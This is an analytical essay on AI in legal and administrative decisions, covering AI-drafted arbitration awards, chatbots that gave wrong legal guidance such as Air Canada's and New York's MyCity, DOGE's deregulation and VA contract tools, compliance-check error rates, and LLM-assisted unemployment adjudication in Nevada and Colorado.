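A losing party can seldom challenge an arbitration award for being wrong, so it may argue instead that someone or something other than the arbitrator made the decision. John LaPaglia, who bought computer games through the online shop Steam, tried this after losing an arbitration against its owner, Valve. He had claimed that Valve's anticompetitive conduct raised prices. The arbitrator combined his case with those of 22 other people and rejected all his claims in January 2025. LaPaglia asked a federal court to set the award aside, arguing among other things that the arbitrator had outsourced his role to AI.

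LaPaglia's evidence, reproduced on Eugene Volokh's legal blog, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), was thin. The award included several uncited facts that were not in the record, including a claim that the children's game Roblox had horror elements. A law clerk asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI had written the Roblox paragraph, and ChatGPT answered that AI was more likely. The uncited facts do raise a real question about whether AI was used, but people also add things they half remember. ChatGPT's opinion about one paragraph of a 27-page award adds almost nothing. Valve replied that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's lawyer for filing citations that AI had fabricated.

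In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California never decided whether the arbitrator had used AI, or whether it would have mattered. Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed LaPaglia's petition on 9 December for lack of jurisdiction. His challenge raised no question of federal law, so the amount in dispute had to exceed $75,000, but the arbitrator had awarded nothing, and LaPaglia had sought at most $9,800.16 in damages in the arbitration. According to Valve, a state court in Washington had already confirmed the award. Many disputes suited to an AI arbitrator are also small, so state courts will probably hear most challenges to its awards.

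A similar argument succeeded in Quebec in 2026. ARIHQ, an association of residential-care providers, challenged an award that relied on legal authorities that did not exist. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* reports that the court annulled the award because the arbitrator had relied on AI to draft it. The court rejected a complaint that the award was contrary to public policy, because an error of law was no ground for annulment, and added that the disputed 90-day notice period was valid anyway. Barry Sookman (2026), a Canadian lawyer, traces the annulment to the principle that parties who select an arbitrator may expect that person to make the decision. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes the ruling as apparently the first by a state court to set aside an award drafted with AI.

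According to Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, the court considered whether the arbitrator had respected the procedure the parties chose. It did not prohibit arbitrators from using AI. If ARIHQ and its opponent had agreed to a machine-drafted award, the objection that the arbitrator departed from their procedure would have been much weaker. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* likewise says the association's opt-in requirement reduces the risk of a claim that the arbitrator exceeded their powers. A builder who agrees to an AI arbitrator therefore gives up one of the few objections that might have worked, even though consent makes the award no more likely to be correct.

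A California law signed on 30 September 2026 provides that an arbitrator "shall not delegate any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), makes no exception for parties who agree to such delegation. The law probably takes effect on 1 January 2027. The American Arbitration Association opposed the bill. Reed Smith predicted in *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) that an earlier draft would make the association's AI arbitrator unavailable in California cases.

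The final wording leaves room for argument. An arbitrator who signs the AI's draft unread has surely delegated the decision, but one who studies the file, compares it with the draft and rewrites the reasons may not have delegated anything. Because the law restricts what an arbitrator may delegate, parties who appoint a model in their contract could also argue that no arbitrator has delegated anything. Someone who interprets the law by its purpose would answer that a legislature worried about AI making part of a decision can hardly have meant to let it make the whole decision. Horton expects a challenge based on the federal Act. Supreme Court precedent bars states from interfering with the basic features of arbitration, so he thinks a complete ban on AI might conflict with the Act.

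### Naming a model of record

The builder and the owner could go further than the association's service by naming a model of record to interpret their contract. They should decide how they will use its answer before they argue about which model to name.

The parties might mean to accept whatever reading the model gives, much as people agree to a price set by a published index. The reading then cannot be wrong, and a party can object only that someone used another version of the model or altered the text. Or the parties might want the true meaning of their agreement and see the model as a convenient way to find it. In that case, proof that they shared a different understanding of "severe weather" should override the model's reading. A clause that only names a model and version does not settle which they meant. Most businesses would probably accept a debatable reading to save time, but not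 an absurd one. Their contract could let a human arbitrator reject any reading that no reasonable person would reach, which is about as lenient as the test courts apply to arbitrators.

**The supplier withdraws the model.** Suppose the supplier retires the named version before the warehouse is finished. The owner wants to use its successor and the builder wants a human. If the parties tested the named version on their contract before signing, the successor is not what they chose, and its reading may differ, as happened when OpenAI replaced the model in the Famiglio experiment. If they only wanted a cheap and quick answer, the successor will do. The exact version number in the clause supports the builder, though the owner could argue that it was included only for clarity. Naming "the supplier's current model" would avoid this dispute, but it would let a company outside the contract change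 the decision-maker at any time. The parties would do better to have a third party keep a copy of an open-weight model, or to name a human who takes over if the model becomes unavailable.

Suppose a builder drafts a construction contract with the same model that will decide disputes under it. California requires neutral arbitrators to disclose anything that could make an informed person doubt their impartiality. A human arbitrator who had helped the builder write the severe-weather clause would have to tell the owner, who would probably object. The model has no loyalty to the builder and, in a new conversation, normally has no access to the old one. But the owner should worry that the builder may have learned while drafting that the model treats a week of rain as severe weather. The builder would then know how the model interprets a clause that the owner thinks is open to interpretation.

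Such a clause is not always unfair. The owner could have put the same question to the same model before signing, which a party can't do with a human arbitrator. If the owner is an experienced developer, a court might see the two parties as equals, one of whom prepared less. The clause looks more unfair if the builder hid its use of the model when asked, or wrote the clause to exploit the model's weaknesses. A promise to exchange all drafting conversations about disputed terms would remove most of the builder's advantage.

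LaPaglia, a consumer, had no real choice about agreeing to arbitrate, because the agreement was part of Steam's subscriber agreement, which customers do not negotiate. The American Arbitration Association expects its tool to be used eventually in consumer and employment disputes. Whether participation would then be voluntary, as the association promises, would depend on what counts as agreeing in advance. If ticking a box under a company's standard terms is enough, the opt-in protects only customers who read the terms and can shop elsewhere.

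The rule against unconscionable terms applies to arbitration clauses too. A district judge refused on that ground to send a dispute with the games company AviaGames to arbitration, in a case that later reached the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (2025). A clause naming a model deserves similar suspicion when the company can replace the model. The company sees thousands of disputes, learns how the model decides them and can name another in next year's terms, while a customer usually has one dispute and learns nothing useful from it until it is over.

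There is still a good argument for using a model here, because few people will hire a lawyer or spend weeks in arbitration over a $60 refund. The model's reading may be the only independent one they get. The company could agree to be bound by the model's answer while leaving the customer free to reject it and go to a human. This would cost the company more than a clause that binds both sides, but it is reasonable for the company to bear that cost since it is the one that wants to use the model.

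### When both parties relied on the same explanation

Suppose the builder and the owner named no model of record. The evening before signing, each privately asked the same model what the weather clause meant. Each got the answer that "severe weather" means storms, floods and similar events, not ordinary rain. Both found this sensible and signed. After the wet spring, the builder argues that 12 days of continuous rain is severe by any normal standard, and the owner produces the two saved conversations.

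They should help the owner a good deal. A meaning that both parties share governs their contract, so the explanation matters as evidence of what the two believed when they signed, even if it is a poor account of English usage. The objections to asking a chatbot for ordinary meaning therefore mostly don't apply, just as a bad dictionary would be good evidence if both parties had relied on its definition.

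The conversations are weaker evidence if the builder disagreed with the explanation or read only its first line. The owner would need evidence that the builder accepted it, such as an email warning a subcontractor that rain would not excuse delays. It would also help if the two had exchanged the explanation before signing, because each would then have known how the other understood the clause, and silence would look like agreement. A judge might not consider any of this if the contract's wording seemed clear enough to exclude outside evidence.

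Querying the model again cannot replace the saved conversations. If the model gives this explanation 80 per cent of the time, two separate conversations will disagree about 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so using the same model does not prove that both parties got the same answer. If the builder had been told that prolonged rain counts, the parties would have had no shared meaning for a court to enforce. The court would have to consider whether either party had reason to know what the other believed. Parties who consulted the model in private probably had no such reason.

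Suppose the contract also names a model of record, which interprets the clause in the builder's favour after the dispute arises. If the parties agreed to accept whatever interpretation it produced, the builder wins, even though both understood the clause differently when they signed. If they chose the model to find out what they had agreed, the owner should win, because the saved conversations are better evidence of that than a new interpretation by a model that has not seen them. The parties could have avoided the conflict by copying the explanation into the contract as a definition of "severe weather", since they would then have had to read it together and the builder might have asked about rain.

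## Guidance and compliance checks based on machine readings

A chatbot's explanation can settle what a contract means if both parties believed it when they signed, but it cannot change what a regulation requires. Suppose a New York restaurant owner asks the city's chatbot whether the restaurant may refuse cash. The answer is yes, so the owner stops taking cash. City law requires businesses to accept it, and the chatbot's answer has no legal force, so the owner is now breaking the law and will have to pay any fine.

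A reliance gap arises when a person follows a machine's statement of a rule, a court or agency later interprets the rule differently, and someone bears the loss. Guidance lacks most of the safeguards that apply to decisions, such as hearings and appeals, because it is not officially a decision.

The gap between official advice and binding rules existed long before chatbots. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), the US Supreme Court ruled against Idaho farmers after a local committee had wrongly told them that their replanted wheat was insurable. The regulations excluded it, and the committee's mistake did not bind the government. The result is harsh, but the opposite rule would let any misinformed official change the law for whoever asked.

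### The IRS's question tree

The IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant asks users a fixed series of questions without using an LLM, and each reply leads to another question or to an answer that people wrote in advance. The law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky examined it as part of their 2019 to 2023 research on automated guidance across the federal government. According to a summary of their case study on the tax blog Procedurally Taxing, the assistant gave some wrong answers about common deductions, including those for work clothes, medical expenses and gifts to charity. It oversimplified the rules, asked too few questions and left out some legal requirements.

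Blank and Osofsky (2025), in *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance*, use the term "simplexity" for presenting complicated law as though it were simple without simplifying the law itself. Suppose a deduction depends on five conditions and an IRS assistant asks about only three. A taxpayer who meets those three but fails the fourth will be told they qualify. The question tree in effect makes the fourth condition irrelevant, although nobody at the IRS decided that it was.

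Cauble (2025), in *Exceptional Cases*, discusses the example of a recent graduate in a first job at a large company who asks an automated assistant whether the cost of an MBA would be deductible. If the graduate is wrongly told yes and deducts, say, $20,000 at a tax rate of 22 per cent, the return underpays by $4,400. After an audit, the graduate owes that sum with interest and perhaps a penalty, and might never have enrolled if the answer had been right. A wrong no would also cost the graduate $4,400, but an audit is much less likely to correct that error because the graduate would never have claimed the deduction. Cauble notes that people misled by informal guidance, automated or not, have limited ability to seek legal relief.

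### An airline that had to pay

Companies have less protection than tax authorities. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's reply, customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to the airline's bereavement policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets between Vancouver and Toronto for C$1,630.36 and applied for a partial refund within a week, but the airline refused to pay.

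British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, found negligent misrepresentation in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that it had been careless in making the statement, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss. The airline denied liability for information from its agents or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It considered the chatbot part of the website and saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

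The tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt the difference between the fare Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fare, C$650.88, but did not reinterpret the refund policy. Interest and fees raised the total to C$812.02.

The decision may protect other customers less than its fame suggests. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never supplied them, so the tribunal did not consider whether a clear disclaimer would have helped the airline. Moffatt had a screenshot, which many customers would not think to take. The airline provided no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation predated the release of ChatGPT, so the error may not have come from an LLM. The tribunal's reasoning would still apply to an LLM, because the tribunal held the company responsible for everything on its website.

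### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners follow the city's rules. The city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages. In March 2024 the nonprofit news site The Markup published the results of its tests of the chatbot in *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*. The table shows some of the wrong answers described in the article, including several found by a housing lawyer.

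| Question | Chatbot's answer | The rule |
|---|---|---|
| May landlords refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers? | Yes | No, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
| May a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a city law from 2020 |
| May a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | No, if the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| May an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
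| May a funeral home conceal its prices? | Yes | No, under a federal rule |

These rules are unambiguous, so the errors differ from the contested readings that trouble judges. The answers also varied. One reporter got the correct answer about housing vouchers, but ten colleagues who asked the same question all got the wrong one.

The Markup could not establish whether anybody had acted on the false information. The city responded by adding a more prominent warning. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes the warning's advice to "always double-check" the answers and not to use them as legal or professional advice. But when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it said yes. The British Columbia tribunal had thought it unreasonable to expect an airline's customers to do such double-checking. At a panel that March,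 Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small businesses, brought up the Air Canada case and said of losing public trust, "That can't happen to government." A misled business owner would probably have found it harder than Moffatt did to recover any money.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot still had problems in 2025. When auditors asked about business waste, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. A question about summer programmes for a "kid 5 year old" produced nothing useful, while one that said "5 year old kid" got a useful answer. The auditors worried that this sensitivity to wording would disadvantage people who have learning disabilities or speak English as a second language.

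The technology office claimed accuracy of over 95 per cent. The auditors objected that it had used the wrong count of prompts as its base. Using the number of questions asked, they calculated rates of 84.8 to 92.7 per cent for August 2025. The two sides also disagreed about how to measure dissatisfaction. Users had asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August and rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors called this 71 per cent dissatisfaction, while the office divided negative ratings by all responses and got about 2.25 per cent. Neither figure is a good measure of legal accuracy, because a shopkeeper who gets a clear, friendly but false answer about tips has no reason to rate it negatively.

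Mayor Zohran Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and put its cost at about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken it down by 4 February. The removal does not help anyone who had already followed a wrong answer.

### A tool for marking rules for repeal

Agencies also use LLMs to review the rules themselves. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, built a tool to find federal regulations to repeal. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, which summarises a Washington Post report, describes a plan to analyse about 200,000 regulations and mark half of them for deletion.

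The housing department, HUD, received a version called SweetREX. Its instructions are in *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a set of government documents released under freedom-of-information law. The tool compares each section of a regulation with the statutes behind it and marks it YES or NO under "Statutorily Required". It also suggests individual clauses to delete. Staff then agree or disagree with the result, or exclude the section from the exercise, and the software drafts the legal documents for the repeal.

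The test can put lawful rules up for deletion. Congress often authorises a department to make whatever rules it needs to run a programme. Under such a statute, a rule giving tenants 30 days to appeal a decision could be lawful without being required, so the correct answer under the heading would be NO, and the rule would be up for deletion. The guide also lists nine criteria for judging regulations. Under one, it is a fault for a rule to go beyond a clear basis in the statute, and under another, it is a fault merely to restate the statute. A regulation avoids both faults only if it adds useful detail without adding anything the statute does not clearly support, and people can disagree for years about whether a regulation does that. A one-word finding on such a question is an example of ambiguity collapse, although here a person can overrule it.

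The form makes it harder to overrule the tool than to agree with it. The guide calls the proposed deletions "the default case", and agreeing with one requires no further analysis. A reviewer who wants to keep a section against the tool's advice has to write three or four sentences on why it is essential, while deleting a section against its advice requires about one sentence.

DOGE's AI tool had made decisions on 1,083 sections of HUD regulations in under two weeks, according to TechSpot. One HUD employee reported several errors. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a person familiar with the documents could not tell from them whether HUD had repealed or written any rule because of the tool. HUD's public inventory of AI uses does not list it, and the department did not answer FedScoop's questions.

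### "Munchable" contracts and drafted rules

In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), wrote a script on his second day that used OpenAI models to decide which contracts the department could cancel. The investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the code and reported that it labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable".

Lavingia instructed the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care. ProPublica found that the instructions did not define several key terms, such as "core medical/benefits", and that the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. The model marked internet service for VA offices as munchable because the service was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". It also recommended cancelling a contract to maintain the ceiling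 lifts that staff use to move patients safely. It had failed to find any of that contract's details, and recommended cancellation because it had no evidence that the contract involved essential care.

The script also misread prices, valuing about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000. Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and said that VA staff later corrected the values. ProPublica noticed that the only clarifications he had added in response to earlier errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Such changes lengthen the list of flagged contracts but don't necessarily make it more accurate.

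A stronger model that read whole contracts would avoid many of these errors, but somebody would still have to decide what "directly supporting" means. A hospital needs electricity to treat patients, but few people would call its electricity bill patient care. Lavingia had in effect written a legal standard into his prompt and left it to be applied by a model that lacked a hospital manager's knowledge. Contractors soon contacted him with questions about the published code. Some hoped to protect their contracts, and an obvious way to try would be to mention patient care in the first 2,500 words.

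Lavingia and the department both said that people reviewed every contract before cancelling it. By June 2025 ProPublica had found that at least two dozen contracts on the script's list had been cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used to develop cancer treatments. This does not prove that the script caused the cancellations.

The department's inspector general reported on the wider cancellation effort in September 2026. Mordowanec (2026), in *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*, reports that the department had terminated 435 of the 2,210 contract actions examined, or about one in five, and had reinstated the others or never terminated them. The cancelled contracts were worth about $1.1 billion, although the department had at first reported $120.9 billion, according to Oliverio (2026), in *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog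 finds*. These figures do not measure the script's accuracy, because the inspector general had been asked about cancellations from 20 January 2025, two months before the script existed. They suggest that a large share of contracts were kept or reinstated after a second review. Heckman (2026), in *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*, reports that strict deadlines sometimes made this review brief, although the terminations generally met the legal requirements.

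ProPublica's *Government by AI?* (2026) reported in January that the Transportation Department planned to go further and use Google's Gemini to write first drafts of regulations, and that its top lawyer had told staff the rules needed to be good enough, not perfect. By then, the department had already used AI on an aviation rule it had not yet published. If a chatbot misstates an existing rule, an expert can still point to the correct text. But if a model leaves an exception out of a draft and nobody notices before the rule becomes final, the law itself lacks the exception. Public comment gives outsiders a chance to catch the omission, but a missing exception is hard to notice.

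### How a compliance check works

A company checking its own compliance takes the regulations as given and looks for places where its documents fall short, which is the reverse of the repeal tool's task. A New York restaurant chain, for example, might use an LLM to check its staff handbook.

The software first extracts each obligation from the law as a short record of who must do what, by when and with which exceptions. The cash rule becomes "a business must accept cash", plus any exceptions the law allows. The software then searches the chain's documents for passages on the same subject and might find "Our airport branch is card-only". Finally, a model compares the passage with the obligation and reports that the chain complies, that it does not, or that the documents are inconclusive. A compliance officer reviews the flagged gaps.

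An error at any of the three steps can make the result wrong. If each step is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only about 86 per cent of the time (0.95³). Errors in the first step are the hardest to notice, because an obligation that the software fails to extract never appears in the report. The check also covers only what the chain has written down, so if the handbook promises to accept cash, the check would miss a "cards only" sign that a manager has taped to the till.

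Compliance checks involve interpretive choices that are easy to miss because they look like data processing. Somebody has to decide whether "should" in a regulator's guidance creates an obligation, and whether a general promise to "follow all wage laws" satisfies a duty to have a written policy on tips. If the software decides, the compliance officer sees a green tick and may never learn that the text needed interpreting.

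Benchmarks suggest that strong models can do the comparison step fairly well when given the right texts. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), Marino and colleagues had an LLM write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for imaginary AI systems. Legal experts judged whether each excerpt complied with particular articles of the EU's AI Act, and the best models' ratings came close to theirs. However, the models did not have to find the relevant passage among thousands of pages. Results on longer rulebooks are less encouraging, since the leniency models showed when applying 57 rules at once would cause a compliance check to miss more breaches.

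### Missed breaches and false alarms

High accuracy on a benchmark can also mislead when breaches are rare. Suppose the chain's software makes 10,000 comparisons, and 1 per cent involve a real breach. The software catches 90 per cent of breaches and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the passages that comply. It will catch 90 breaches, miss 10 and raise 495 false alarms, so only about 15 per cent of its flags will point to real breaches.

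If *b* is the share of comparisons that involve a breach, *r* the share of breaches caught and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that identify actual breaches is *rb*/(*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). The table keeps *r* at 90 per cent and varies *b* and *f*.

| Breach rate | False-alarm rate | Breaches caught | Breaches missed | False alarms | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 900 | 100 | 450 | 67% |
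| 1% | 5% | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 1% | 90 | 10 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 9 | 1 | about 500 | 2% |

The software in the second row is right in about 95 per cent of comparisons, but a program that never flagged anything would be right in 99 per cent. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know how many breaches the test contained.

The software is still useful. At ten minutes each, a person would need about 1,670 hours to make all 10,000 comparisons but fewer than 100 to review the 585 flags. However, a reviewer who has dismissed five false alarms in a row may dismiss the sixth flag even if it is real. Raising the threshold for flagging would reduce this risk, but the software would probably also miss more breaches.

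The chain would have trouble finding out how many breaches it had missed. A random check of 300 of the 9,415 unflagged comparisons would have about a 72 per cent chance of including none of the ten missed breaches. The chain would learn more by planting 100 known breaches in copies of its documents and counting how many the software caught, though planted breaches may be easier to find than real ones.

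### Translating the rule into code once

Chatbots and compliance checkers usually reread the rule for each question. An agency could instead translate the rule into program code once, have people inspect it, and run the same code on every case. Supporters call this "rules as code". It revives the expert systems of earlier decades, but an LLM can now draft the code.

Georgetown University's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) tested whether language models could answer questions about the rules of American food-assistance and health-insurance programmes and turn those rules into code. Chatbots gave mixed answers, and some of the wrong ones sounded confident. The code was better when the policy's logic was simple, the prompt was detailed, and the model had the relevant policy text and a template to fill in. The researchers concluded that models could support the work but that people had to review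 the output.

A chatbot, a programmer or the users themselves could end up interpreting the food-assistance programme's household rule. The rule treats people as one household if they live together and customarily buy and prepare food together. Suppose two flatmates share dinner most evenings but buy their own breakfasts and lunches. A chatbot that reads the rule has to decide what "customarily" means for them each time they ask. A programmer could instead define it as more than half of all meals, which would settle the question for all flatmates in advance. Or the program could ask, "Do you customarily buy and prepare food together?" The flatmates, rather than the programmer, would then have to interpret the word, probably without realising it.

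As with the old expert systems, a lawyer can find such a definition and have it changed, but reviewers tend to check the lines in front of them and can miss a condition that was left out. The IRS's assistant left out legal requirements even though it had a fixed set of questions. It helps to run the code on cases that courts or officials have already decided, because a wrong result can reveal an omission that nobody spotted in the text. Someone also has to update the code whenever the law changes, whereas a chatbot can work from the new text as soon as its search finds it.

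Code can widen the reliance gap by repeating one error across many cases. If a court later rules that flatmates who share only dinners do buy and prepare food together, the half-of-all-meals definition will have been wrong for every such pair. But if the agency has kept the applicants' details, it can run the corrected code on the old cases and list the people it owes money or an explanation. New York could not easily have done this for its chatbot's users, because the city's stated policy was to delete most of their data within 30 days.

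## Benefit claims decided with the help of language models

A care worker in Colorado quits a job at a nursing home and claims unemployment benefit. On the form, the worker mentions being left alone with too many patients at night. The employer tells the state that the worker left for no good reason. The state pays benefits to people who earned enough beforehand and lost their job through no fault of their own, so an adjudicator has to find out what happened on those nights and decide whether it meets the legal test. Either side can appeal, which leads to a hearing before an administrative law judge.

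*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) studied this process from inside Colorado's labour department. The state's code on labour and employment is nearly 400,000 words long, and exchanging questions and answers with the two sides can take weeks.

An LLM could draft the adjudicator's questions, work out whether the law treats unsafe staffing as a good reason to leave, write the decision, or flag the file because something in it looks wrong. Mistakes do more harm in some of these tasks than in others. If a question is badly chosen, the adjudicator can ask another, but a misreading of the law can lead to the worker losing the benefit, and a false flag can delay payment while somebody checks. The amount of evidence also varies by task. Researchers have tested question drafting in a randomised trial, while the best-known tool for reading the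 law and drafting decisions has no published results from live use. Agencies that flag cases often do not disclose whether they use an LLM.

### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada has come closest to having an LLM decide claims. When a claimant or employer appeals, a referee holds a hearing, takes evidence from both sides and must issue a written decision within 30 days. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* described the state's plan in 2024. The software runs on Vertex AI, a Google cloud service, and searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals. It uses the hearing transcript and documents to draft a decision that approves, denies or modifies the claim. The referee then signs the draft or, if they disagree with it, revises it, in which case the agency investigates the discrepancy.

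Investigating disagreements is a good way to find faults in the software, but it also makes signing a little easier than objecting. DOGE's repeal tool had the same effect for the staff who reviewed regulations.

The project took much longer than planned. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* reported in 2024 that the state had more than 10,000 outstanding appeals and hoped to start using the tool that summer. In March 2026, the rollout was still weeks away, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. In tests on old appeals, the tool had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and had failed to gather information from all the documents. Christopher Sewell, who directs the state's employment agency, said the agency had fixed both problems but teaching the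 AI to rule accurately "is taking a lot longer than we thought". The price had reached $2.6 million, of which the state had spent about $1.1 million. The pandemic backlog that prompted the project had subsided.

The agency had announced results well before this. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*, its chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, spoke in May 2025 as though the tool were already in use, and the state estimated that it had made the process four times faster. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service*, the agency's entry for a 2025 award, claimed that decision time had fallen by up to 75 per cent, which is the same speed-up. It also claimed that consistency had "significantly improved", but gave no accuracy figures. The full rollout had not yet happened, so these numbers probably describe tests or limited use.

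How much time the tool saves depends on how carefully referees check its drafts. Officials told The Nevada Independent that a decision takes from ten minutes to several hours without AI, while the tool can produce a draft in five minutes. Human review can add 10 to 30 minutes. A decision would therefore take 15 to 35 minutes with the tool, which is longer than a simple ten-minute decision took before but much shorter than a three-hour one. Stanfield gave lower estimates of two minutes for the draft and three to five for the review.

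He argued that referees can check drafts quickly because they attended the hearing and know what to look for. This is plausible when a draft garbles a witness's story, but less convincing for the faults that appeared in testing. A referee might confirm in five minutes that a cited statute exists, but could hardly confirm in that time that nothing in a thick file contradicts the draft. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the promised savings appear only "if the review is very cursory".

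Nevada does not require claimants to consent to the tool's use. The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column published after the rollout, says that they cannot opt out and may not know the tool is being used. As of early December 2026, the agency appeared not to have published figures from live appeals on accuracy, how often referees change a draft, or how often courts reverse the result.

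### What a 90 per cent success rate means

The contract with Google requires a 90 per cent success rate, measured by how often state workers judge the tool's decision correct. At that rate, staff would accept 900 drafts out of 1,000 appeals and reject 100. The rejected drafts do little harm if referees rewrite them properly. Claimants are at risk when a referee accepts a wrong draft, because it becomes the decision.

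The success rate does not show how many of those there are. Suppose staff never reject a correct draft but reject only a share *d* of the wrong ones. Then 100 rejections imply 100/*d* wrong drafts in total.

| Share of wrong drafts that staff notice | Drafts accepted | Drafts that are wrong | Wrong drafts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Half | 900 | 200 | 100 |
| A quarter | 900 | 400 | 300 |

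The tool would meet its target in every row. Worse, careless checking raises the success rate. If 200 drafts are wrong and staff notice a quarter of them instead of half, the rate rises from 90 to 95 per cent, while the number of wrong decisions sent out rises from 100 to 150. State senator Skip Daly, a critic of the project, expects something like this to happen: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

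Staff can also reject a draft that was right, so the tool's real accuracy could be above 90 per cent. An overall rate is also uninformative if most appeals should end the same way. Suppose the original decision deserves to stand in 800 of the 1,000 appeals. A program that upheld every decision would be right 80 per cent of the time and wrong about everybody who deserved to win. Nevada would learn more by having referees decide a set of old appeals before they see the drafts, and then reporting the results separately for appeals that should succeed and appeals that should fail. Giving each appeal to two referees would also show how often referees agree, which is the natural standard for judging the tool.

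Such a test should check especially for errors of fact. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court cannot replace the referee's judgment with its own on questions of fact. A court can correct a decision that applies the wrong statute, but if the draft includes a warning that the employer never gave, and the referee signs the draft, that error may survive the appeal.

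### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Colorado researchers tested a more modest tool much more carefully. It used two small language models based on Meta's Llama 3. The first read the initial claim and suggested topics to follow up, such as an "accusation of falling asleep on night shift". The adjudicator chose among these topics or typed other instructions. The second model then drafted questions for the worker or the employer, which the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to. Neither model interpreted the law or recommended a result. Claimants' data had to stay in the state's secure system, so the researchers used models they could run there, which were weaker than the leading commercial ones.

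Eight adjudicators took part. The researchers selected 200 old claims filed by people who had quit their jobs and gave each claim to four adjudicators, two working with the tool and two without. Each adjudicator handled ten claims a week and alternated weekly between using the tool and working without it, with the starting condition chosen at random. One adjudicator was promoted and left early, and the study produced 788 sets of questions. Six reviewers from the department then made 1,598 comparisons between pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them. Some comparisons included the questions officials had originally sent or the model's unedited drafts.

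All eight adjudicators called the tool useful and said they would use it at least sometimes, though only half thought it saved time. On average it saved four seconds per draft, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adjudicators who used it asked slightly more questions, 4.3 on average instead of 3.8, but were no more likely to send any questions at all. The reviewers showed no clear preference between drafts written with and without the tool.

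The model looked much better when compared with the department's past work. Reviewers preferred its unedited drafts in 54 per cent of comparisons and the department's original questions in 31 per cent. Magesh and colleagues call this a significant improvement, but it rests on only 90 comparisons, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Reviewers also preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote in the trial without the tool to the original ones, by 56 per cent to 26. An agency that had compared the software only with its old files would have credited it with an improvement that staff also achieved without it.

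Magesh and colleagues suggest several reasons why the unaided staff did so well. The department chose the participants, who may have been better than average. They had no backlog to clear and could see the whole claim on one screen. They may also have taken more care because they knew they were being studied. The researchers think the tool would probably help a department in a crisis, with thousands of claims and many new recruits. That is a reasonable guess, but the trial did not create those conditions.

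The tool may also reduce differences between adjudicators. Two participants said it often helped them find topics they would have missed. Reviewers rated the questions these two wrote without the tool below their colleagues', and the gap disappeared when they used it. This matters because a claimant's benefits should not depend on which adjudicator handles the claim. But the result is based on two people, whom the researchers grouped by their survey answers, and a larger trial might not repeat it.

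Adjudicators sent the model's draft unchanged only 22 per cent of the time, and reviewers strongly preferred the edited versions to the model's drafts. This is good evidence that people can work with a draft without automatically approving it. Editing also used up the time drafting saved, which supports the Nevada critics' doubt that a state can have both careful review and large savings. The trial did not measure whether better questions led to more correct decisions, fewer rounds of questions or fewer appeals.

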